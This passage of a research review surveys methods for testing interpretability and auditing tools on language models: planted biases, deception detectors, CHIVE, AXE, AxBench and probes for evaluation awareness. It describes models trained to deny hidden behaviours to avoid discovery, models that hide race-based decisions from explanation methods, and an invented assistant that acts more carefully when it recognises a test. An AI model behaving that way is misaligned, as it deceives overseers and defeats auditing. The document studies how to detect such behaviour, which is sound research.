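Wang and colleagues then planted biases in a model that answers medical questions. Some versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and some favoured low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 versions that reliably showed one of these biases. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. The racial bias was more visible to white-box tools in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but the gender bias was less visible in models that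 had kept more of their conversational ability. Being closer to the original model therefore doesn't consistently make a planted behaviour easier to find. These are correlations, so another aspect of the training could have affected both the models' abilities and the audits.

The damage can be reduced by moving the trained weights partway back towards the original ones:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

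The value of *q* sets how much of the training is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. In one model with the age bias, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 restored some of the lost medical accuracy without weakening the bias. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to be useful. Wang and colleagues recommend this adjustment, and prefer training on pairs of answers to training on examples alone. They advise against mixing in ordinary conversations by default, because this made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

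A developer who tests a tool on models with one planted behaviour and one kind of training learns little about how well it would work on other models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several behaviours, training methods and original models, and matching how often each behaviour appears. A tool that did well on all of these would deserve more trust, but nobody knows whether a behaviour that arose in ordinary training would be easier or harder to find than any of the planted ones.

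### When the planted label is in dispute

All these tests assume that the experimenters know for certain what they planted. That is reasonable for a preference for Italian food, but much less so for deception. Testing a tool meant to detect strategic deception by an AI requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that no adequate set of such examples exists. It identifies several obstacles to collecting one, and concludes that the proposed workarounds are valuable but don't seem sufficient by themselves.

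The decision-tree models with misleading explanations show why it is hard to label a model deceptive. Such a model's explanation might be that it recommended a car because of its colour, when its rule used only condition and price. The experimenters know this is false because they planted both the rule and the explanation. But the model may have learned one habit for deciding and another for giving reasons, without representing the reasons as false or aiming to mislead anyone, and many people would not call that deception.

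The same question arises for the models that learned not to confess their hidden behaviours. One of them might represent the fact that it flatters users and deny it to avoid discovery, or it might have learned only that a denial is the usual reply to such questions. Its answer could be identical in both cases. To label the answer, researchers would need to know what the model represents as true and the purpose of its denial, which is what they hoped to learn from the detector. If they label every denial as deceptive, a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising denials.

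## Testing explanations by what they predict and what they help with

A researcher can test an explanation of what a model does without knowing the true cause. She can work out what the explanation predicts for an altered input, then run the model on that input to check the prediction. For example, researchers may never agree on whether a model's denial of some behaviour is deceptive, but they can find out whether the model still denies it when the question changes. She can also test whether an interpretability tool helps people do something useful, such as control what a model writes, better than simpler methods do.

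### Predicting answers to altered questions

The first kind of test measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

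Chen and colleagues trace the idea to work by Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017 and Hase and Bansal in 2020, and say their own paper was the first to apply it to explanations in free-form language. Earlier tests of such explanations asked people to predict the answer to the same question the explanation was about, but the explanation often reveals that answer.

They measure two things. Let *C* be the set of altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Then

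precision = (questions in *C* to which the model gives the implied answer) / (all questions in *C*)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in *C*).

"All birds can fly" covers more varied questions than "eagles can fly", so it is more general, but it is less precise if the model answers that penguins can't.

Language models wrote the altered questions, and three people judged what the explanation implied about each. The judges could use common knowledge, such as that penguins are birds, and they set aside questions that the explanation didn't settle. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. In one case, GPT-4's explanation was that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but its answer to an altered question was that pork belly isn't hard to find there. Precision was unrelated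 to how plausible people found an explanation, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using human judgement to measure faithfulness.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret alone, because an observer might have guessed many of the answers without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore both have the observer predict the model's answer first without the explanation and then with it. The improvement is the explanation's *uplift*.

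### Behaviours that nobody planted

Most tests of this kind have used narrow settings, such as a hint that the experimenters put in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours that arise by themselves. Their procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. **Sample.** They run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
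2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a response shows it.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour. After each edit it collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The evaluation uses only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

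In one investigation, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
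|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Rename only max, to a | about 17% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | about 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | about 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | about 73% |

The agent concluded that the names caused Gemma's error by suggesting the limits of a range. The rest of the script can't be the cause, since the error was just as common without it.

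Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as ground truth, because many such explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the rest. For example, renaming the parameters to a and b changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Leaving a gap between the thresholds is sensible because small differences are often luck. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses will differ by 10 points or more in about half of comparisons, even if nothing has changed. The false claims aren't easy to spot, since each describes an edit that the agent thought worth trying.

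### Whether tools that read activations help

A second agent, the predictor, received a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). All three had helped investigators in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

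| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's worse. The tools also didn't help Opus on a second model, Qwen3-8B. The other two predictors were tested only on Gemma. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight run in which another AI model tried to improve the prompts and settings.

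This may be because the NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Of 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions that the predictor read stated the cause for only 3 (0.6%). Checking every position in the conversation raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

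Some descriptions misled the predictor. When a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that can't generate text. The descriptions showed no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, and the predictor correctly inferred that a reminder about what chatbots do wouldn't help.

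In auditing games, a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that the prompt doesn't mention, so an investigator can easily notice it. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so the investigator has to pick it out from the many other things there.

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors only read activations, not patch them or steer the model, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test therefore doesn't measure the value of causal methods. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit.

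CHIVE's explanations also describe a model's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. The renaming experiment shows that the names matter, but not how Gemma's layers turn "max" into an upper limit. The agent still has to think of which edits to try. If it were investigating the hiring system that rejected clerks, it would probably vary their education and experience, and might never add a line about floor-buffing.

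Supporters of these tools could reply that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain odd behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test was small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, but it shows that a tool can seem to have discovered something that a good guesser would have thought of anyway.

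Uplift also depends on who is predicting, so the same explanation can get a good or a bad score. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. The strong predictors had been doing well from the conversation alone, and confident, specific errors in the explanations misled them.

### Scoring the label of a latent

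Researchers use prediction in a similar way to check labels for SAE latents. The method dates from 2023, when Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model. They then gave a language model only the label and some new text, and it predicted how strongly each word would activate the neuron. They scored each label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Korznikov and colleagues used a version that needs less compute because it predicts only which texts will activate a latent at all.

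Suppose a latent responds to every ball sport, but its label is "baseball". Of 100 new texts, 20 are about baseball, 20 are about other ball sports, and 60 are about something else. The label predicts activity in the 20 baseball texts and is right each time, so its precision is 20/20 = 1. But the latent is active in 40 texts, so the label's recall, the share of active texts that it predicts, is 20/40 = 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

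F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

Now suppose the researcher tests the label only on the 60 unrelated texts and the texts that activate the latent most strongly, which happen to be about baseball. Precision and recall are both 1, so she can't tell that the label is too narrow. A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset, as *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes, citing earlier work by Bolukbasi and others.

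Even if an explanation scored perfectly on every possible text, we would know only when the latent is active. We would not know whether the model uses it. Nor would we know whether the model learned it, as Heap and colleagues showed using random networks.

### Scoring feature rankings without a reference answer

Prediction can also help choose between explanations that rank the features of an input by importance. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four common methods to one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. One method ranked the patient's family history first, and another ranked her blood glucose first. Their test, AXE, scores such rankings as follows:

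1. Take the few features that the explanation ranks highest for a given case.
2. Find the real cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the original case.
4. Repeat this for every case. The score is the share of correct guesses.

Suppose the four kinds of photograph in the cat network's dataset are equally common and each explanation names one feature. Take a photograph with ears and a tail. If the explanation is "ears", its neighbours are the other photographs with ears. The network calls all of them cats, so the guess is right. If the explanation is "tail", its neighbours are the photographs with tails, and the network calls only half of them cats. Over the whole dataset, "ears" scores 100% and "tail" about 50%. Rawal and colleagues got nearly the same scores from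 an artificial dataset with this structure.

But if every photograph has both features or neither, "tail" also scores 100%. Rawal and colleagues leave out artificial inputs because a model's behaviour on unrealistic cases can be misleading. Without those inputs, AXE can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the data.

Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, feed a model artificial variations of a case. A dishonest developer can exploit this with a model that decides by race on real cases but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. The explanation then names the harmless feature. In their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues made ten models of this kind, which discriminated by race or sex. AXE scored the correct explanation at 0.96 to 1.00 and the false ones at 0.68 to 0.77, so the correct one scored higher for every model. Two measures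 that rely on artificial variations did worse, with one failing for three of the ten models and the other for seven.

This was a favourable test for AXE, because each model used only one feature, and neighbours that share that feature nearly always get the same prediction. A harmless-looking feature that closely tracks race, such as a person's neighbourhood, would be harder to rule out. The scores for the diabetes patient are also less informative than they look. SHAP got 1.0 and the other methods got 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but AXE used only five neighbours, so each difference of 0.2 probably represents one neighbouring patient.

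In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply AXE to groups of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. The paper repeats the results for the ten models, so it isn't independent confirmation. AXE uses only a model's predictions on real data, so if two models agree on every case, any explanation gets the same score for both, even if one model uses ears and the other uses tails. Rawal and colleagues claim only that AXE can distinguish models whose predictions differ.

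### Competing with simple methods

Researchers can test how well the tool that produced an explanation performs useful tasks, instead of scoring the explanation itself. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting whether a text contains a concept, and *steering*, which means making a model include the concept in its answers. It takes its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from existing labels for SAE latents in two Gemma models.

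One of the simplest competing methods is difference-in-means. The researcher averages the activations for inputs that contain the concept and subtracts the average for inputs that don't. In the cat network, the activations average (1.5, 2) for photographs with ears and (−0.5, 1) for those without. The difference is (2, 1), which is exactly the direction for ears.

For steering, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

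score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge into every sentence therefore earns nothing if the answer no longer makes sense. These are average results:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a language model) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
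| LoRA (brief further training) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a new method by Wu and colleagues) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering. Because the concepts came from the latents' own labels, the detection result also suggests that many of the labels were poor. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words, but didn't improve steering. So a latent can detect a concept well and still give little control over it.

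Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen then labelled latents with users' tags from online forum posts and chose a steering strength for each latent. With these changes, SAEs came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, though they still trailed prompting. This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the latents that best matched a tag and passed a test related to steering, and a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no such latent. The method also needs labelled data, and avoiding that need was one of the main attractions of SAEs.

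Other comparisons in 2025 also found no consistent advantage for SAEs. Kantamneni and others built probes from SAE latents and tested them in difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. The SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training data, and made SAE research a lower priority. In all of these comparisons the researchers chose the concept first, so they didn't test whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody had thought of.

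### Whether a useful tool needs a true explanation

The case for judging interpretability by such tasks is that their results can be checked. Researchers can count how many harmful requests a probe catches, even though they have no list of the concepts that Gemma really uses. Simple baselines also make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. For example, a latent that catches 90% of harmful requests would be less impressive if a word count caught 91%.

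Many of these tasks have little practical value in themselves. For example, anyone who can run the CHIVE experiments doesn't need to predict their results. Karvonen and colleagues argue that interpretability tools matter most when no experiment on the prompt can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. Tools can't be scored on such questions, so the researchers recommend scoring them on questions of the same form whose answers can be checked. A tool that fails on the checkable questions deserves less trust on the harder ones, but success carries over only if the two kinds of question are similar in the ways that matter.

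The main objection is that a tool can be useful even if the explanation behind it is false. Examples are the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined and a patch that controls a model through a dormant route. Prompting was the best steering method in AxBench, but it reveals nothing about a model's internals, so steering scores do not measure understanding.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs a filter that works, but it doesn't need to know why the filter works, as long as future requests resemble those in the test. Someone who needs a true explanation can choose tasks on which a false one should fail. For example, the random highlights wouldn't help anyone predict how the model's answer changes when a highlighted word is deleted.

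Astronomers faced the same problem. For more than a thousand years they used Ptolemy's model, in which the Sun and planets circle the Earth, to predict where planets would appear. The model was useful even though it was false. It also implied that Venus could never look nearly full from the Earth, and in 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it could. That ruled out Ptolemy's model, but it didn't establish that the Earth moves, because Tycho Brahe had proposed a model that predicted the same phases of Venus, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

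## Building a case for one finding whose true cause is unknown

Galileo could rule out Ptolemy's model because it and its rivals made different predictions about Venus. A researcher who finds something odd inside a language model can likewise look for places where competing explanations predict different results, even though nobody can tell her the right answer. The numbers in the following example are invented unless they come from a named study.

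An AI assistant manages the files on people's computers. When a prompt describes a test, the assistant asks for permission before deleting a file 40% of the time. It asks much less often with real requests, so tests make it look more careful than it is. A researcher runs an unsupervised search of the assistant's activations and finds a direction along which prompts from tests have high readings. The researcher suspects that this direction represents whether the assistant takes its situation to be a test.

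### Writing down the claim and its rivals

Before running any more experiments, she writes down her claim and two other explanations of the same pattern:

- The direction has a high reading when the model takes its situation to be a test, and this makes the model ask for permission.
- The direction responds to formal wording, which is more common in tests.
- The direction responds to the layout of exam questions, such as lettered options.

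She also tests the direction on prompts that she didn't use in the search. If the search covered 2,000 directions, and each had a 1% chance of separating tests from real requests by luck, about 20 would seem to work. A direction that worked by luck will probably fail on new prompts.

But new prompts from the same source can't rule out the other two explanations. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined 400 prompts that several studies have used to look for signs that models recognise tests. A classifier using only word counts separated the tests from the real requests almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), so a direction that responded only to style could also do well on these prompts.

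The researcher needs prompts on which her three explanations disagree, so she varies the content and the layout separately. Some casual messages mention that someone will grade the assistant's work, and some real requests have lettered options. She counts the direction as active if its reading is above a threshold that she fixed beforehand. It is active on this share of the prompts:

| | Casual message | Exam layout |
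|---|---|---|
| Describes a test | 70% | 90% |
| Real request | 10% | 30% |

Describing a test raises the share by 60 points in either layout (70 − 10 and 90 − 30). Exam layout raises it by 20 points whether or not the prompt describes a test (90 − 70 and 30 − 10). When she rewrites the casual real requests in formal language, the share rises from only 10% to 11%. So formal wording doesn't explain the readings, and layout explains a small part of them.

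A real experiment of this kind went worse for the direction. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. One probe learned from the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual chats. Another learned from a mixture in which tests and real requests each came in both layouts. They classified this share of prompts as tests:

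| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual prompts from a test | Casual real requests | Real requests in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Mixture | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had mostly learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting real requests in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on the probe.

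The mixed training seems to solve the problem, but the evidence is weaker. The casual prompts from a test were the opening lines of dialogues in a reasoning benchmark. A reader might not guess that they came from a test, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. The labels also record only where a prompt came from, which may differ from how the model classified it. A model could reasonably classify a real request as a test if someone has rewritten it as a multiple-choice question, and a probe that detected this would be right about the model.

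### Removing the direction

The researcher next checks whether the direction affects what the assistant does. If *h* is an activation and *d* is the direction, with length 1, she replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*,

which sets the reading along *d* to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. She tries this on 500 casual prompts that describe a test, so that neither formal wording nor exam layout can account for the result. The assistant asks for permission on 200 of them before the change and on 50 afterwards. The rate has fallen from 40% to 10%, a cut of 30 points.

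Disturbing any part of a network might have some effect, so she repeats the experiment with 100 random directions, changing the activations by the same amount each time. The largest cut is 12 points. The empirical *p*-value is

(1 + number of random directions with a cut of at least 30 points) / (1 + number of random directions) = (1 + 0)/(1 + 100) = 1/101 ≈ 0.01.

The formula adds 1 because her own direction is one of the 101. If it were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 101 chance of producing the largest cut. The *p*-value can't go below 1/101 with only 100 random directions, so it would be the same if the largest random cut had been 29 points. She should therefore report the 30-point and 12-point cuts as well.

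The comparison also depends on what she counts as random. Noël recalculated published scores for directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises a test. Each score was the best result from any layer of the model, and even a meaningless direction can do fairly well in one layer out of dozens. Noël made meaningless directions by randomly swapping the two labels within each pair of prompts. On average, these reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format. The choice of baseline also changed the results for Noël's own directions, which scored below random vectors in six of seven models but below directions made from swapped labels in only three.

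The researcher could make her comparison stricter by using other directions from the same search. These carry information about the prompts, so removing one is more likely to disrupt the assistant than removing a random direction. She also can't yet rule out the dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues described.

### Predicting new cases

So far she has evidence that the direction affects how often the assistant asks for permission. To test whether her explanation of the direction is useful, she makes 200 new edits to prompts and asks a colleague to predict whether each will change the assistant's behaviour. He gets 140 right (70%) from the prompts alone and 142 right (71%) after reading her explanation.

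This difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose the explanation led him to correct 12 wrong predictions and spoil 10 right ones (140 + 12 − 10 = 142). If each of these 22 changes was equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would happen about 83% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −4 to +6 percentage points.

The direction matters to the assistant's behaviour, but the researcher hasn't shown that her description of it adds predictive value. The description may still be true. As in CHIVE, the predictor may have got most of what he needed from the prompts. He can see that a message mentions grading, and he may guess that the assistant will be more careful. The interval also includes useful improvements, so a larger test might find one.

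She would learn more from edits for which her explanation and her colleague's first guess predict different results. The errors could also suggest another explanation. If many of them involve teachers who want help with marking, the direction might respond to any mention of tests, whether or not the model represents itself as taking one. She would need new prompts to check this, because she can't confirm an explanation with the same errors that suggested it.

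### When a second method adds evidence

She could also ask an activation oracle whether the model represents a prompt as a test, and compare its answers with the direction's readings. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each method gives a positive result in 80% of the cases where the model takes a prompt to be a test, and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. A positive result from one method then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which turns even odds into 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the methods make their errors independently, positive results from both raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the oracle always makes the same errors as the direction, the probability stays at 80%.

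Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, because nobody can look up a person's true level of honesty or intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished reliability, which is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between very different ways. To establish validity, they required evidence of both *convergent validity*, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and *discriminant validity*, meaning that measurements of different traits don't agree too closely.

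A 1934 study of schoolchildren shows why both are necessary. When classmates rated each other, their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The scores depended much more on the method than on the trait, perhaps because children gave the classmates they liked high ratings for everything.

The researcher can apply this by measuring formal wording as well as testing, each with a direction and with the oracle. Her correlations might look like either of these cases:

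| Measurements compared | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by direction, testing by oracle | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Testing by direction, formality by oracle | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Testing by direction, formality by direction | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The two methods agree about testing to the same degree in both cases. But in case B, the testing direction agrees almost as well with the oracle's measure of formality as with its measure of testing, and even better with the formality direction. The testing direction may therefore be measuring something that formal prompts and tests have in common. This check works only if she varies testing and formality separately in her prompts, since otherwise the two would rise and fall together whatever the methods measured.

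Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared two measures of evaluation awareness on six open models. For the first, they made a direction from pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. For the second, another language model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed that the model knew it was in a test. The correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, about what random directions gave. Yet steering four of the models along the direction raised their average judge scores, and the largest increase ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points across models.

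The low correlation is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. Every prompt in that comparison came from the same honesty test, so the prompts hardly varied in whether they were tests. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, which left little variation for the direction to predict. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case the two would be accurate measures of different things.

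### Thermometers before anyone knew the temperature

Scientists once had to validate thermometers without knowing any true temperatures between the freezing and boiling points of water. The philosopher Hasok Chang described how they did it in a 2004 book, summarised in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, scientists would have needed to know the temperature already.

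In 1772, Jean-André De Luc reported testing thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50 degrees, and mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But the test assumes that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. Others disputed this, and nobody could check it without a good thermometer.

Henri Victor Regnault avoided that assumption in the 1840s by asking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 354 with one type of glass and 360.5 with another. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to roughly 340 degrees.

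A similar test would count against many of the directions that Noël studied. He wrote six ways to present a prompt as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then made a direction from each of the 36 pairs. Directions made with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions made with different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, even though they were supposed to measure the same thing. Changing the wording is therefore a more independent check than repeating the measurement with new tasks.

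The prompt's wording could reverse a conclusion. When Noël changed only how the prompt described ordinary use, the correlation between model size and the published type of score went from +0.94 to −0.82 across the same four models. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël could reproduce either sign by choosing the wording. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but Noël also found both signs in two other model families.

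Regnault's test could only eliminate thermometers. If two types had each been consistent but had disagreed, it could not have shown which was right. Agreement between different types of instrument can help settle such cases. NYU's notes on a later chapter describe the dispute over the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of furnaces by how much clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang judges each of their methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's, but they agreed with each other and not with his. Methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

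When instruments disagree, it can be hard to know which one works. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the *experimenter's regress*. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors and found none. They couldn't tell whose detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Physicists can partly solve this problem by feeding a detector an artificial signal of known strength, just as interpretability researchers plant behaviours in models. But they must then assume that a real signal would affect the detector in the same way.

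### When explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and co-authors compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had met this problem in their daily work. Practitioners used no principled approach to resolve it.

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things. In the cat network, slightly changing the ears in a photograph with ears and a tail won't change the answer, so a method that measures the effect of small changes could give the ears no importance. Deleting the ears does change the answer, so a method based on deletion would give them a lot. Both results are correct, and a researcher who knows what each method measures doesn't need to choose between them.

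A researcher can't settle a real conflict between methods by counting how many support each side, because several may share an assumption. Probes trained on the same benchmark questions and casual chats could all detect exam layout rather than testing. CCS and PCA can likewise agree because both find whatever is most prominent in the activations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods explain them more similarly. This could be useful if it makes models simpler to explain. But once a model is trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

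### What to report

There are two recent proposals for what a case like this should include. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring five things, for which they give formulas. The researcher could report:

| Dimension | What she measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between the direction's reading on a prompt and the effect of removing it | 0.50 |
| Completeness | Share of prompts on which removal has a meaningful effect | 300/500 = 0.60 |
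| Stability | Average similarity of the directions from repeated searches | 0.45 |
| Causal validity | Necessity, the share of the behaviour that disappears | 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 |
| Human interpretability | Improvement in her colleague's predictions | 142/200 − 140/200 = 0.01 |

Causal validity also includes specificity, which is the effect on the behaviour in question divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If removing the direction changes the behaviour in question by 30 points, but also lowers accuracy on maths questions by 6 points and the rate of apologies by 14 points, specificity is 30/(30 + 6 + 14) = 0.6. She could get a perfect score of 1 by comparing only with behaviours that the direction doesn't affect, so she should choose the comparison behaviours before seeing the results.

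Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all five dimensions, not only the favourable ones, along with baselines and failures. They acknowledge that other formulas may suit some cases better, that thresholds for success can be arbitrary, and that studies with people are expensive. Their measure of attribution faithfulness treats the effect of an intervention as the ground truth, so a direction that works through a dormant route could score well. They suggest looking for confounding factors when using probes, but a researcher can compute all five scores without testing a rival explanation.

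Lee and colleagues give no such scores, but they put more weight on rival explanations by requiring claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a neuron might detect either doctors or men. Both explanations could be reproducible, so only predictions about new sentences can decide between them. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. They judge that probing is reproducible but sparse autoencoders are not. Noël's results suggest that this rating of probing is too high, at least when the direction comes from a single wording.

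The two proposals can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. The researcher's claim correctly predicted that the direction would be active on casual messages about tests, while both rival claims predicted that it would not, and this counts in its favour by Lee and colleagues' standard. But by Barez and colleagues' measure of human interpretability, the claim improved predictions by only 0.01. A good report would include both results, because a claim can do better than two rivals without adding anything to what a careful reader could learn from the prompts.

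She should also list the wordings and directions she tried and, like Lin and Liu, state her assumptions, such as that removing the direction did not open another route. Her main conclusion could be: "Removing this direction makes the assistant ask for permission less often in tests. The direction responds mostly to descriptions of a test and partly to exam layout. We have not ruled out that it responds to any mention of testing."
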